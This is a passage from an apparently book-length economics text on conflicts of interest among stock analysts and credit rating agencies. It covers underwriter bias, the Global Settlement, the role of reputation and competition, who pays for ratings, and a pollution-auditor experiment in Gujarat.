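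Analysts' pay gave them a personal stake in their employer's banking business. According to Michaely and Womack, it depended mainly on their outside reputation and the revenue they brought in. Analysts who contributed to underwriting deals could earn bonuses two to four times those of analysts who did not. Some banks also discouraged criticism directly. In 1992, the *Wall Street Journal* reported a Morgan Stanley memo setting out a policy that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

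### The same new shares, recommended by different analysts

An underwriter's analyst might be biased, but might also know more about the company, having helped to examine it before it went public. Michaely and Womack tested which effect was stronger. If better information outweighed bias, share prices should have risen more when the underwriter's analyst recommended a share than when other analysts did, and the recommended shares should have performed better afterwards.

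They followed 391 companies that went public in the United States in 1990 and 1991 and collected the recommendations that brokers issued during each company's first year. Of the 214 buy recommendations, 112 came from the lead underwriter's own analyst and 102 from analysts elsewhere. The sample contained only three sell recommendations, none from a lead underwriter. The table shows average returns after subtracting the return on companies of similar size.

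| Period | Underwriter's analyst said buy | Another analyst said buy |
|---|---|---|
| 30 trading days before the recommendation | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around it | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| From the recommendation to three months later | +3.6% | +12.5% |
| From the recommendation to a year later | −5.3% | +13.1% |

Underwriters' recommendations did worse than other analysts' by 18.4 percentage points over the year. The gap was still 15.5 points after Michaely and Womack controlled for the company's size, its industry and the timing of the recommendation. Investors seem to have expected some bias, since prices rose 1.7 points less when the underwriter's analyst made the recommendation. That difference was only marginally significant, and it was far too small to offset the gap in performance.

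The gap looks larger when measured from the day of the share sale. Over two years, shares recommended only by their own underwriter trailed those of similar companies by an average of 18 percentage points, while shares recommended only by other analysts beat those of similar companies by an average of 45. But this comparison favors the other analysts, because they could wait to see which shares rose before recommending them.

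Differences in skill do not explain the results. At 12 of the 14 large underwriters in the study, analysts' recommendations of other banks' new listings did better than their recommendations of their own bank's. If each bank's analysts had judged both groups equally well, the chance of at least 12 banks showing this pattern would have been less than one in a hundred.

Honest enthusiasm is harder to rule out. Suppose five banks estimate the value of a share worth $15, and their errors are independent, with a standard deviation of $2. If the company hires the bank with the highest estimate, that bank will value the share at about $17.33 on average, even though all five were honest. The same arithmetic applies to rating shopping. An analyst may also become attached to the price at which the bank sold the shares. An analyst who sincerely thought a share was worth $18 will see a bargain at $14,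 which could explain why underwriters' analysts so often recommended shares that had just fallen.

Michaely and Womack described their results to 31 finance professionals and asked whether honest selection or a conflict of interest explained them better. Of the 26 who replied, 23 chose the conflict of interest, including 10 of the 13 investment bankers. Those bankers were admitting a fault in their own business, which makes their answers somewhat more credible, but the survey was small and measured only opinions.

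A company selling shares can be sued under securities law over what it tells investors, so it may keep quiet about good news that it can't yet prove. In *Conflict or Credibility*, Spindler defends the conflicted research by arguing that a favourable report from the underwriter's analyst could credibly convey that news. However, if analysts had usually been passing on good inside information, the shares they recommended should have done better than the others, and in Michaely and Womack's sample they did worse.

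### Different advice for different readers

Large investors read recommendations more sceptically than small investors did. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Are small investors naive about incentives?*, studied trading on the New York Stock Exchange after analysts issued recommendations. They treated large trades as institutional and small trades as individual, which is only a rough guide because institutions can split their orders.

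Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that large traders bought after a "strong buy", did not react to a "buy", and sold after a "hold", as if each recommendation were about one step too generous. Small traders took the recommendations literally, buying after a "buy" and doing nothing after a "hold". Large traders also discounted favourable recommendations more heavily when the analyst's employer had underwritten the company's shares. Small traders did not make this distinction, and their trading earned them poor returns.

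This division weakened reputational discipline. Fund managers could punish a broker by trading elsewhere, but they had less reason to because they had already corrected for the bias. Small investors bore more of the cost without noticing it, like the trusting investors in models of rating shopping.

In later research, the pair compared analysts' recommendations with their earnings forecasts, which large investors followed closely and small investors mostly ignored. An analyst who is sincerely too enthusiastic about a company should be too optimistic in both. But affiliated analysts issued more favourable recommendations and less optimistic forecasts, and those with the most favourable recommendations made the lowest forecasts. The pattern did not hold for unaffiliated analysts.

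A low forecast can also please a company, because its managers look good when they beat it. Affiliated analysts were especially likely to bias their forecasts downward just before a company announced its earnings. The bias in their recommendations reached the readers least likely to correct for it, while the analysts could use their forecasts to impress fund managers. Honest enthusiasm alone does not easily explain this combination. The practice varied widely among analysts, though, and the same individuals tended to keep distorting their advice.

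### Brokers without banking clients

Cowen, Groysberg and Healy (2006) found in *Which types of analyst firms are more optimistic?* that analysts at firms that paid for research from both underwriting and trading made less optimistic forecasts and recommendations than analysts at firms with no underwriting business. Optimism was particularly low at the largest underwriters. If underwriting were the main cause of analysts' optimism, analysts at firms that did no underwriting should have been the least optimistic.

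According to a working-paper abstract quoted in the blog post *Brokerage firms' research is more optimistic than that of the major investment banks*, neither the banks' stronger reputations nor the kinds of clients the brokers served fully explained the difference. The researchers concluded that sales and trading gave analysts strong incentives to be optimistic.

This finding is compatible with Michaely and Womack's because the two studies made different comparisons. Suppose a bank covers 100 companies, 10 of them clients. If it rates clients half a step too high and the rest a tenth of a step too high, its average bias is 0.14 steps. A broker that rates every company 0.2 steps too high is more optimistic overall, but the bank inflates its clients' ratings five times as much as other companies'. Cowen and colleagues' evidence therefore doesn't rule out favouritism by the banks, though it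 suggests that separating research from banking would leave much of the optimism in place.

### What the Global Settlement changed

Regulators nevertheless concentrated on the influence of investment banking. Deutsche Bank and Thomas Weisel Partners joined the original ten banks in the Global Settlement in 2004. Stempel (2025), in *Two investment banks seek freedom from US SEC analyst research settlement*, puts the settlement's total at $1.5 billion. The banks had to separate analysts from bankers, pay for independent research and publish standard disclosures. They could no longer tie analysts' pay to banking revenue, and a chaperone had to be present when an analyst and a banker communicated.

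Buy recommendations became less common afterwards and sell recommendations more common. That alone is weak evidence of greater honesty, since share prices had just collapsed and new industry rules made brokers publish more about their past recommendations. Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009) found in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* that favourable recommendations became more informative as they became rarer. Neutral and unfavourable ones became more common but less informative, and recommendations as a whole became less informative. Affiliated analysts were no longer more likely than others to issue favourable recommendations, but they remained reluctant to issue unfavourable ones.

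Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller (2017), in *Investment banking relationships and analyst affiliation bias*, separated the settlement's effect from that of the industry rules, which applied to every bank. They compared each recommendation with the median for the same share, so that they would not mistake a general fall in optimism for a fall in favouritism. For example, if the median was hold and an analyst at the company's own bank said buy, that analyst was one step more favourable than the median. They counted a bank as the company's own if it had sold the company's shares or bonds or advised it on mergers.

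Between 1998 and 2009, according to Larocque's summary of the study (2017), the bias at the twelve sanctioned banks fell by as much as 81 per cent after the settlement and had disappeared by the end of the period. It remained strong at large unsanctioned banks, where affiliated analysts still issued more favourable recommendations and fewer unfavourable ones. The researchers concluded that the industry-wide rules had done little to limit bankers' influence there.

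The remaining bias at the sanctioned banks came from analysts who had worked there before the settlement. Analysts hired after it showed none, which suggests that the banks had changed how they hired or trained people. At the other banks, both groups were biased.

The study cannot show which part of the punishment worked, because the sanctioned banks paid large penalties, suffered public embarrassment and accepted court-enforced restrictions all at once. They were also not a random group, since regulators targeted the banks with the most evidence against them. But the other banks watched the same scandal and presumably knew that investors were now suspicious of analysts. If fear for their reputations had been enough to curb favouritism, theirs should have faded too.

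Results for merger advice are less clear. *Was the Global Settlement Effective in Mitigating Systematic Bias in Affiliated Analyst Recommendations?* (Wu, Wilson and Wu, 2015) found mixed evidence of optimism among analysts whose employers advised on mergers in the 90 days before a deal became public.

The settlement also made research harder to pay for. The dissertation *The Global Settlement, All-Star Analyst Departures, and Their Impact on the Capital Markets* (2016) attributes the departure of many leading analysts to the restriction on pay, and finds that the banks they left lost underwriting business. As banks cut back, other suppliers grew, including independent research firms and firms that sold research sponsored by the companies it covered, according to IR Impact's *Analyst settlements and bad banking behavior* (2014). Sponsored research has the same basic conflict of interest as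 the issuer-pays model in ratings.

### The end of the settlement's restrictions

The restrictions on the banks have now ended. A court loosened some of them in 2010. In June 2025 Piper Sandler and Stifel, two banks still bound by the settlement, asked a judge to release them from the rest, and others followed in December. The SEC announced its consent on 5 December in *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025), and the court later approved the change. In his *Statement On The Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025), SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda called the requirements outdated and costly and said that ending them would improve the supply of research.

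Banks still have to follow Rule 2241, which the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, adopted in 2015. In *Time to Move On*, FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, says the rule covers more than 250 firms besides those in the settlement. Bankers may not review draft research, supervise analysts or influence their pay. Analysts may not seek banking business, and their pay may not depend on their contribution to it. The main loss is the universal chaperone requirement. Firms must still have barriers between analysts and bankers, but they can decide when a chaperone is necessary.

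Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, warned in the *Wall Street Journal* that the change could corrupt analysts again. He cited an analyst outside the settlement who had improperly sought a role for his bank in a proposed 2014 share sale. Cook replied that FINRA had punished that conduct, and that analysts at several settlement banks had done the same over that sale. So neither the settlement nor the industry rules of the time had prevented such behaviour.

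Corwin and colleagues' findings partly support Levitt, because the settlement succeeded where industry-wide rules had failed. But their data end in 2009, six years before FINRA adopted Rule 2241, so they cannot show how well the present rule works without the settlement. It is also unclear whether ending the restrictions will produce much more research. Cook cites a 2022 SEC staff study that found shrinking coverage, especially of smaller companies, and he attributes the decline to several causes.

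SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, proposed in *Form Meets Function* (2025) replacing some specific disclosures with a standard statement that a firm may have business with the company its analyst covers. Firms would add details when they judged a conflict to be material. A statement that appears on every report would not help readers tell affiliated analysts from others, which small investors were already failing to do.

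FINRA's October 2026 agenda includes plans to streamline the research rules. FINRA held a roundtable in January and is still consulting, but has not yet filed a proposal with the SEC. Any new version must keep some separation between analysts and bankers because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the Enron scandal, requires it.

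## When reputation restrained analysts and when it did not

Rules that separate analysts from bankers would matter less if analysts who pleased bankers damaged their own careers. Earnings forecasts are a good place to look for this effect because companies report earnings regularly, so investors soon learn how far off each forecast was. A mortgage bond, by contrast, can take years to default. Investors can also compare an analyst's forecast with others of the same figure, which makes bad luck a weaker excuse.

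### Which analysts got better jobs

In *Analyzing the Analysts*, Hong and Kubik (2003) studied the careers of about 12,000 analysts at some 600 brokerage firms between 1983 and 2000. They had no data on pay, so they looked at moves into and out of the ten most prestigious firms, where an analyst could earn over $15 million a year. These were the firms that did best in *Institutional Investor* magazine's annual poll of fund managers, which names the best analysts in each industry as "All-Americans".

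To measure accuracy, Hong and Kubik ranked the analysts covering each company. If there were five, the closest forecast scored 100, the next 75, and the least accurate 0. They averaged each analyst's scores over three years. They measured optimism by how often an analyst's forecast was above the average of the others. The table shows how the chance of a move in a given year differed for analysts at the extremes.

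| Analyst's record | Moving down from a top-ten firm | Moving up to a top-ten firm |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance | 7.8% | 2.7% |
| Least accurate tenth | +4.8 points | −1.4 points |
| Most accurate tenth | −2.5 points (not reliable) | +1.1 points |
| Most optimistic tenth | −3.2 points | +2.5 points |
| Least optimistic tenth | +0.4 points (not reliable) | −0.3 points (not reliable) |

Accuracy clearly helped analysts' careers, which contradicts the view that brokers cared only about selling shares. But optimism helped too, even among equally accurate analysts, and it nearly doubled the chance of moving up. These estimates are based on only about 150 moves down and 170 moves up, so their exact sizes are uncertain.

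Hong and Kubik asked why, in that case, all analysts weren't optimistic. They suggested that some had scruples, and that it takes skill to support a high forecast with a convincing report. Merrill Lynch's choice of internet analyst shows that a firm might prefer an optimist. Jonathan Cohen relied on valuation models and would not go along with companies' own projections. After he left, Merrill hired Henry Blodget, who was happy to go along with them. When the shares Blodget had championed collapsed, Merrill gave him the coveted assignment of covering Microsoft.

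Brokers were more forgiving of inaccuracy when an analyst covered companies that the broker had recently taken public. Ranking among the least accurate tenth raised an analyst's chance of moving down by about 6 percentage points if the analyst covered no such companies, but by only about 4 points if they made up 5 per cent of the analyst's coverage. Optimism also gave more protection to analysts who covered such companies. Both differences are significant only at the 10 per cent level.

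The penalty for inaccuracy also shrank in the stock boom, from 8.1 points in 1986–1995 to 4.6 points in 1996–2000. The reward for optimism seems to have grown in the same years, but that change could be due to chance. Rating agencies' incentives to be accurate weaken in booms as well.

### The safety of the consensus

Fear of losing their jobs can also make analysts copy others. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts, and also over forecasts far from the consensus, even when their accuracy was the same. In an earlier version, Hong and colleagues reported that older analysts strayed further from the consensus and tended to publish first.

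A young analyst who expects a company to earn $2.40 a share when everyone else says $2.00 therefore has reason to publish something closer to $2.00. Mariano's model of rating agencies predicts the same behaviour from advisers who want to look competent. This harms investors who rely on the average forecast. If ten analysts make independent errors with a standard deviation of 20 cents, the error in their average has a standard deviation of about 6 cents. If nine of them copy the tenth, the standard deviation of the error in the average stays at 20 cents.

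Brokers punished bold forecasts but rewarded optimistic ones. An analyst could be optimistic without being bold, because the optimism score counts how often a forecast was above the consensus, not how far above. Analysts could reach the most optimistic tenth with about 65 per cent of their forecasts above the consensus, each by only a cent or two. The safest course for a young analyst was probably to forecast slightly above the consensus, since an investor checking a single forecast would find little to object to.

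### Reputation against commissions

Analysts whose employers do no investment banking still have to choose between a good reputation and quick income. Using Australian data from 1992–2002, Jackson (2005), in *Trade Generation, Reputation, and Sell-Side Analysts*, found that optimistic analysts brought their brokers more trading, but so did analysts with high reputations, and accurate analysts gained better reputations.

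Reputation thus had a cash value, but it could restrain an analyst only if it was worth more than the gains from optimism. Suppose optimistic forecasts would bring in an extra $100,000 of commissions this year, while accurate ones would build a reputation worth an extra $30,000 a year from next year. With a discount factor of 0.9, that reputation is worth $270,000 to an analyst who expects to benefit from it indefinitely. To one who expects to leave the business after four more years, it is worth about $93,000, less than the commissions from optimism. Analysts in Hong and Kubik's data stayed for a little over four years on average, although that figure includes people who had only just started when the data ended.

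Jackson showed that analysts' optimism can persist in equilibrium without banking ties. This helps explain why Cowen and colleagues found so much of it at brokers that did no underwriting.

### The analyst's name and the bank's name

An analyst and a bank both have a reputation to lose, but a biased report doesn't harm them equally. *The Effectiveness of Reputation as a Disciplinary Mechanism in Sell-Side Research* (Fang and Yasuda, 2009) treats the two reputations separately, counting analysts as reputable if they were All-Americans and banks if they ranked highly as underwriters.

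An analyst's personal reputation and the bank's reputation were both associated with better forecasts overall. But when conflicts of interest became more severe, the forecasts of analysts at top banks who were not All-Americans got worse relative to those of other analysts, while the forecasts of All-Americans at top banks got relatively better. Fang and Yasuda concluded that personal reputation was an effective restraint on conflicts and that the bank's reputation alone was not.

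One likely reason is that a bank's analysts share its reputation. If a biased report does $1 million of damage to the reputation of a bank with 50 analysts, the analyst who wrote it bears perhaps $20,000 of that, and may earn more from the underwriting deal. An All-American who loses the trust of fund managers bears most of the damage personally. Top banks also do more underwriting, so they often have the most to gain from risking their reputations, even though those reputations are the most valuable.

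Banks sometimes protected their reputations by punishing careless analysts. According to the Smith School of Business, Oya Altinkiliç and her colleagues found that analysts who issued negligent reports, such as those that were overly optimistic or only repeated earlier news, were less likely to be promoted and more likely to move down. Top banks punished them more than other banks did. This fits Fang and Yasuda's finding if banks punished carelessness in general but tolerated optimism about their own clients, as Hong and Kubik's results suggest.

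*Financial Analysts and Collective Reputation* (Bonini, Pavesi and Scotti, 2011) presents a model in which analysts do not become steadily more honest as their profession's reputation improves. They are generally more truthful when investors are less sure how able analysts are as a group.

Personal fame was not a complete safeguard either. Hong and Kubik found that ranking in the least accurate tenth raised an ordinary analyst's chance of moving down by 5.2 percentage points but an All-American's by only 1.6. Stars therefore had more freedom from their employers, which they could use to resist pressure or to be careless. Mary Meeker and Blodget, two of the best-known internet analysts, both drew criticism for keeping buy ratings on shares that were collapsing. Fund managers may also have elected analysts who were already independent, in which case the title was mainly a sign of honesty and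 had less effect on how analysts behaved.

Reputation restrains analysts only while their jobs are worth keeping. *Regulations and Brain Drain* found that the All-American analysts who left investment banks after the Global Settlement had been more informative than the remaining analysts covering the same companies.

### Fund managers as a check

Large investors vote in the poll and direct trading commissions, so an analyst has most reason to be careful about shares those investors own. In *Conflicts of Interest in Sell-side Research*, a 2005 draft of an article published in 2007, Ljungqvist, Marston and colleagues studied recommendations from 1994 to 2000. They found that analysts were more favourable than the consensus when their bank had a relationship with the company, and less so when institutional investors owned more of its shares. Where institutions were present, earnings forecasts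 were also more accurate and analysts downgraded shares sooner after a severe fall in price.

Institutions prefer large companies, which also attract more analysts and more news, so the influence of institutions is hard to separate completely from that of competition. If institutions did restrain analysts, they did so least for shares owned mainly by individuals. Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that individuals were also the investors who took recommendations literally.

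### What happened when a rival disappeared

Comparing companies that have many analysts with companies that have few is a poor test of competition, because analysts tend not to cover shares they dislike. Hong and Kacperczyk's *Competition and Bias* uses mergers between brokerage firms instead. If both firms have an analyst covering the same oil company, the merged firm usually keeps only one, so the oil company loses an analyst for a reason unrelated to its prospects.

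The study used 15 mergers between 1984 and 2005, which affected 948 companies. It compared each company with others of similar size, valuation, past returns and number of analysts, from the year before the merger to the year after. The affected companies lost one analyst on average, and the remaining forecasts became more optimistic. On a $100 share, the average forecast of annual earnings had been about $2.79 too high, and that overestimate grew by 13 cents relative to the comparison group.

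Hong and Kacperczyk found no sign that the merged firms had dismissed their more pessimistic analysts, which could have explained the increase in bias. The bias also rose by almost as much, 11 cents, among analysts at firms that took no part in the merger. Actual earnings did not change, so forecasts must have risen.

Most companies in the study had plenty of analysts. Losing one made no reliable difference to the bias at companies that had more than 20. It raised the bias by 17 cents on a $100 share at companies that had between six and 20, and by 78 cents at those that had five or fewer.

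This pattern fits the idea that one independent analyst can expose the rest. If each analyst has a 10 per cent chance of being someone the company cannot influence, a group of five has a 41 per cent chance of including at least one such analyst. Losing one member lowers that chance to 34 per cent. In a group of 21, losing one lowers it only from 89 to 88 per cent.

Competition among analysts also makes it more expensive for a company to suppress bad news. In a model by Besley and Prat that Hong and Kacperczyk use, the company must pay every analyst as much as that analyst would gain from being the only one to publish the news. If that gain is $5 million, the company must pay $20 million to silence four analysts and $100 million to silence 20. Meredith Whitney's career suggests how large the gain can be. In October 2007, as a little-known analyst at Oppenheimer, a smaller brokerage, she published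 a very negative report on Citigroup. More than 20 analysts covered the bank, and others then reported the same bad news. Whitney became famous enough to start her own advisory business.

Hong and Kacperczyk found that optimism raised an analyst's chance of moving to a larger firm by more when fewer analysts covered the same companies.

Less biased forecasts are not necessarily more accurate, though. *Does Competition Induce Hardworking or Herding?* points out that losing a rival could make analysts less accurate by making them lazier, or more accurate by making them less afraid to depart from the consensus. In the 2017 published version of *Does the scope of the sell-side analyst industry matter?* (2013), Merkley, Michaely and Pacelli found that the number of analysts covering an industry affected the accuracy, bias and informativeness of other analysts' work there, in addition to the effect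 of coverage at each company. An industry typically includes about 176 companies with analyst coverage, and an airline analyst's departure could affect forecasts even for airlines that he or she never followed.

### Why competition helped here and hurt in ratings

The contrast may come partly from the quality of the evidence. Broker mergers remove analysts almost at random, whereas the effect of Fitch's growth on corporate ratings is disputed. The harm from competition is better established in structured finance, where the ratings market differs from the market for analyst research in ways that could also contribute to the contrast.

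A company cannot hide an unwelcome forecast, so an extra analyst does not help it shop for a favourable opinion, as an extra rating agency can. This probably explains much of the difference between analysts and rating agencies, but visibility alone isn't enough to keep opinions informative. Companies could not suppress ratings from Moody's or S&P either, yet Becker and Milbourn found that those ratings became less informative as Fitch grew.

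Analysts also wanted access to managers, and Ke and Yu (2006) found that some analysts used biased earnings forecasts to improve it, whether or not their employer did investment banking. These analysts typically issued an optimistic forecast early on, then a pessimistic one that the company could beat shortly before the earnings announcement. Analysts who did this were more accurate and less likely to be fired. The labour market rewarded this bias because it led to private information.

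That result also weakens the argument that analysts behave better because their errors show quickly, since an analyst whose final forecast will soon be checked can still bias the earlier ones. *Career concerns of banking analysts* describes the same sequence among analysts who cover banks. Their first forecast of the year was relatively optimistic, and their last relatively pessimistic, for banks that might later hire them, but not for other banks. The more biased analysts were more likely to move to a more prestigious bank, and the pattern strengthened after the Global Settlement.

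Hong and Kacperczyk's results provide a more direct test of whether competition helps mainly because forecasts can be checked quickly. The loss of a rival had about twice as much effect on forecasts of long-term growth as on shorter-term forecasts, relative to their normal variation. If quick checking were the main reason, the effect on long-term forecasts should have been smaller, because they take years to prove wrong. Hong and Kacperczyk suggest that competition may matter more where forecasts are hard to verify. Their results for buy and sell recommendations point the same way but are statistically weak.

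Fast feedback still helps investors judge which analysts are good. Hong and Kubik found that an analyst's accuracy relative to rivals predicted job moves, while the absolute size of the errors did not. Regular earnings announcements let investors make this comparison. In the model in Sangiorgi and Spatt's *The Economics of Credit Rating Agencies* (2017), rating agencies also care about their reputation relative to competitors, but lower fees weaken the effect.

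Analysts lobbied fund managers heavily for votes in the annual poll, which would be a poor restraint if the managers voted for charm. Fang and Yasuda (2013), in *Are Stars' Opinions Worth More?*, checked the votes against returns from 1994 to 2009. For investors who received recommendations early, the All-Americans' picks beat other analysts' by up to 0.6 percentage points a month after adjusting for risk. The All-Americans did better both before and after their election, so the voters were recognising real skill. Investors without early access earned only an extra 0.3 points a month, and only from the top-ranked stars' buy recommendations, so the poll worked best for the people who voted in it. Rating agencies have no close equivalent to the poll.

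The most important factor seems to be whether the additional adviser depends on the company's approval. *Do Security Analysts Discipline Credit Rating Agencies?* (Fong, Hong and colleagues, 2022) found that companies' credit ratings became more optimistic when the companies lost stock analysts for unrelated reasons. Analysts' earnings reports contain information about default risk, so an agency finds it harder to justify a high rating when many analysts are publishing objective reports. Stock analysts don't compete with Moody's for rating fees, and a bond issuer can't replace a strict agency with a lenient analyst. The analysts restrained ratings by publishing information, much as the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones did.

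### When the record changes

An analyst's reputation also depends on an accurate record of past advice. In *Rewriting History* (2009), Alexander Ljungqvist, Christopher Malloy and Felicia Marston compared seven copies of a widely used database of analysts' recommendations, obtained between 2000 and 2007. Entries for past years should have been identical in every copy, but between 1.6 and 21.7 per cent of the matched entries differed from one copy to the next. Some recommendations had changed, some entries had appeared or disappeared, and others had lost the analyst's name.

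The changes were systematically related to the analyst's reputation, the broker's size and status, and how bold the recommendation had been. They also affected how profitable analysts' advice seemed to have been, and how consistently individual analysts seemed to have picked good shares.

If five of an analyst's ten recommendations were good, deleting two of the bad ones raises the success rate from 50 to 63 per cent. Removing the analyst's name from those two instead has the same effect on the analyst's own record but leaves the broker's total unchanged. Either change misleads investors about the analyst, whether it was deliberate or a mistake.

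The comparison covered recommendations. Hong and Kubik used earnings forecasts from the same supplier, so the comparison does not directly undermine their results. Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston could detect the changes because they had older copies of the database. An investor with only the latest copy would have seen a history that looked complete and plausible.

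## What happened when payment, disclosure or liability rules changed

Rating agencies and stock analysts differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which incentive matters most. A rule change gives a cleaner test, because the same agencies or analysts keep judging the same kind of thing while one incentive changes. Changing who pays or chooses them affects what they gain from a false report. Disclosure rules, lawsuits and traded prices affect how likely they are to be exposed or how much they would lose if they were.

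### S&P's move to issuer fees

S&P began charging the issuers of corporate bonds in July 1974, four years after Moody's. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the gap disappeared. Anything that affected ratings generally, such as a recession, should have moved Moody's ratings as well.

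S&P raised its ratings only on bonds whose issuers probably paid larger fees or had more to gain from a higher rating. A general change in S&P's methods would not have affected only those bonds. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which lowered a bond's yield by roughly 10 basis points and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

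This is good evidence that charging issuers makes ratings more generous, but weaker evidence that it makes them less accurate, because the benchmark was another agency's ratings and not the bonds' later defaults. S&P's ratings may have been too strict when investors paid for them.

### Egan-Jones as a check on S&P

Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?*, compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, began to cover it. Afterwards, S&P's ratings responded more to changes in credit risk. The market also reacted more to S&P's rating changes, according to the CFA Institute's digest of the study, *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality* (2014).

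S&P still charged issuers after Egan-Jones began covering them, but someone was now more likely to expose a bad rating. However, Egan-Jones decided which companies to cover, and it may have chosen those that investors were already worried about. S&P might have looked harder at those companies even without Egan-Jones's coverage.

Some of S&P's improvement could also have come from better information from companies rather than from fear for its reputation. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* reports that managers volunteered more bad news once Egan-Jones covered their company, especially where issuer-paid agencies tended to inflate ratings. Coverage by S&P had no such effect.

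Egan-Jones's investor-paid ratings were not clearly better than the issuer-paid ratings of S&P and Fitch. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, found that S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. The source of payment alone therefore doesn't explain the differences in accuracy. Investor payment may still be useful, since competition from Egan-Jones may have made S&P more accurate.

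### Why investors rarely pay

Photocopying helped end the original investor-pays model, and investors can still use a rating without paying for it. Suppose a rating costs $60,000 to produce and is worth $3,000 to each of 50 funds. If the agency charges $3,000, it needs 20 subscribers to cover its costs. But once a few subscribers trade on the rating, the bond's price moves, and the other funds can infer much of the rating's content from the price. If only 15 funds subscribe, the agency loses $15,000, even though the rating is worth $150,000 to the funds as a group.

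*The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (Bongaerts, 2019) modelled competition between investor-paid and issuer-paid agencies. In the model, the investor-paid agency is more accurate, but free-riding helps keep it from dominating the market. Its presence lowers welfare because both agencies spend money on the same research. This seems at odds with Xia's finding that a second agency improved S&P's work, but both results can hold if the improvement cost more than it was worth.

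Investors don't always want accurate ratings either. A fund loses money when an agency downgrades a bond it owns. Demos' *Reforming the Rating Agencies*, a paper from an American think tank, describes how large institutions under the old model used their influence to prevent downgrades or get advance warning of them. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some of those bonds may have been safer than the market thought, but the upgrades would also suit investors who want extra interest without extra capital requirements, as the life insurers that bought private ratings did.

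The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) argues that issuer payment gives markets a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that even among mortgage securities and CDOs, lower-rated bonds defaulted more often over ten years. That shows the agencies could rank these bonds by risk, but the main complaint was that they had rated nearly all of them too highly.

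Some Chinese agencies are now experimenting with charging investors, after several top-rated companies defaulted. Caixin Global's *In Depth* (2025) predicts that summaries will stay free while readers pay for the full analysis. The agencies would then be selling the analysis, which is harder to copy than the grade.

### Plans to take the choice away from issuers

Mathis and colleagues proposed a platform-pays model, in which an issuer would pay a central platform, and the platform would choose and pay the rating agency. An agency would then have no reason to build a reputation for leniency, because issuers couldn't reward it with more work.

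The economist David Raboy proposed a similar plan for the United States in January 2009, in a paper for the panel that oversaw the bank rescue. As Demos describes it, an independent clearinghouse would assign each security to an agency at random and set the fee by the security's complexity. A charge on financial transactions could fund the system. The agency would collect its fee even if it judged a security too complicated to rate. Under the existing system, it had a strong incentive to rate every security it received. The clearinghouse would also give more work to accurate agencies and could suspend the worst.

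Representatives Brad Sherman and Stephen Lynch proposed a clearinghouse inside the SEC in November 2009. Colleagues on the House committee did not dispute that it could work, but several objected to imposing such a large change on the industry. The Senate passed a version for structured finance in 2010, but the final Dodd-Frank Act ordered a study first, and regulators never set up the system.

Judging accuracy would have been the hard part. One measure proposed in the plan was how often an agency's investment-grade bonds defaulted or lost substantial value. An agency could get a perfect score on that measure by rating every doubtful bond as junk. A clearinghouse would therefore need to penalise excessive caution too, and it would have to wait years for enough defaults to tell skill from luck.

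### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested the idea of assigning advisers in a different industry, through a two-year experiment with 473 of the most polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. These factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution board. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their licences. But factories paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors had therefore probably not taken all the measurements.

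About half of the plants, chosen at random, entered a new system in 2009. The researchers randomly assigned each one an auditor and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings, usually within two weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, paying the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

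The table compares auditors' reports with repeat measurements near the end of the experiment. "Just below the limit" means between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal maximum.

| Measure | Plant chose the auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, when repeated | 19% | 14% |
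| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants the researchers had assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. Each firm risked the same reputation and licence in both kinds of audit, so neither its reputation nor its character can explain the difference, and neither can more honest firms joining the new system.

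The plants responded by polluting less. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research centre that took part, reports a 28 per cent drop. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

The experiment can't show which reform had the largest effect, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped at plants with assigned auditors when the auditors began to earn bonuses for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues expected the reforms to depend on one another. A plant can bribe an assigned auditor if nobody repeats the readings, and an auditor who wants to be rehired still gains from leniency even when the readings are repeated.

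Increasing state inspections had a smaller effect. In a preliminary report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the same researchers described a parallel experiment that raised official inspections from two to four a year. Inspectors found more violations, but pollution did not fall reliably.

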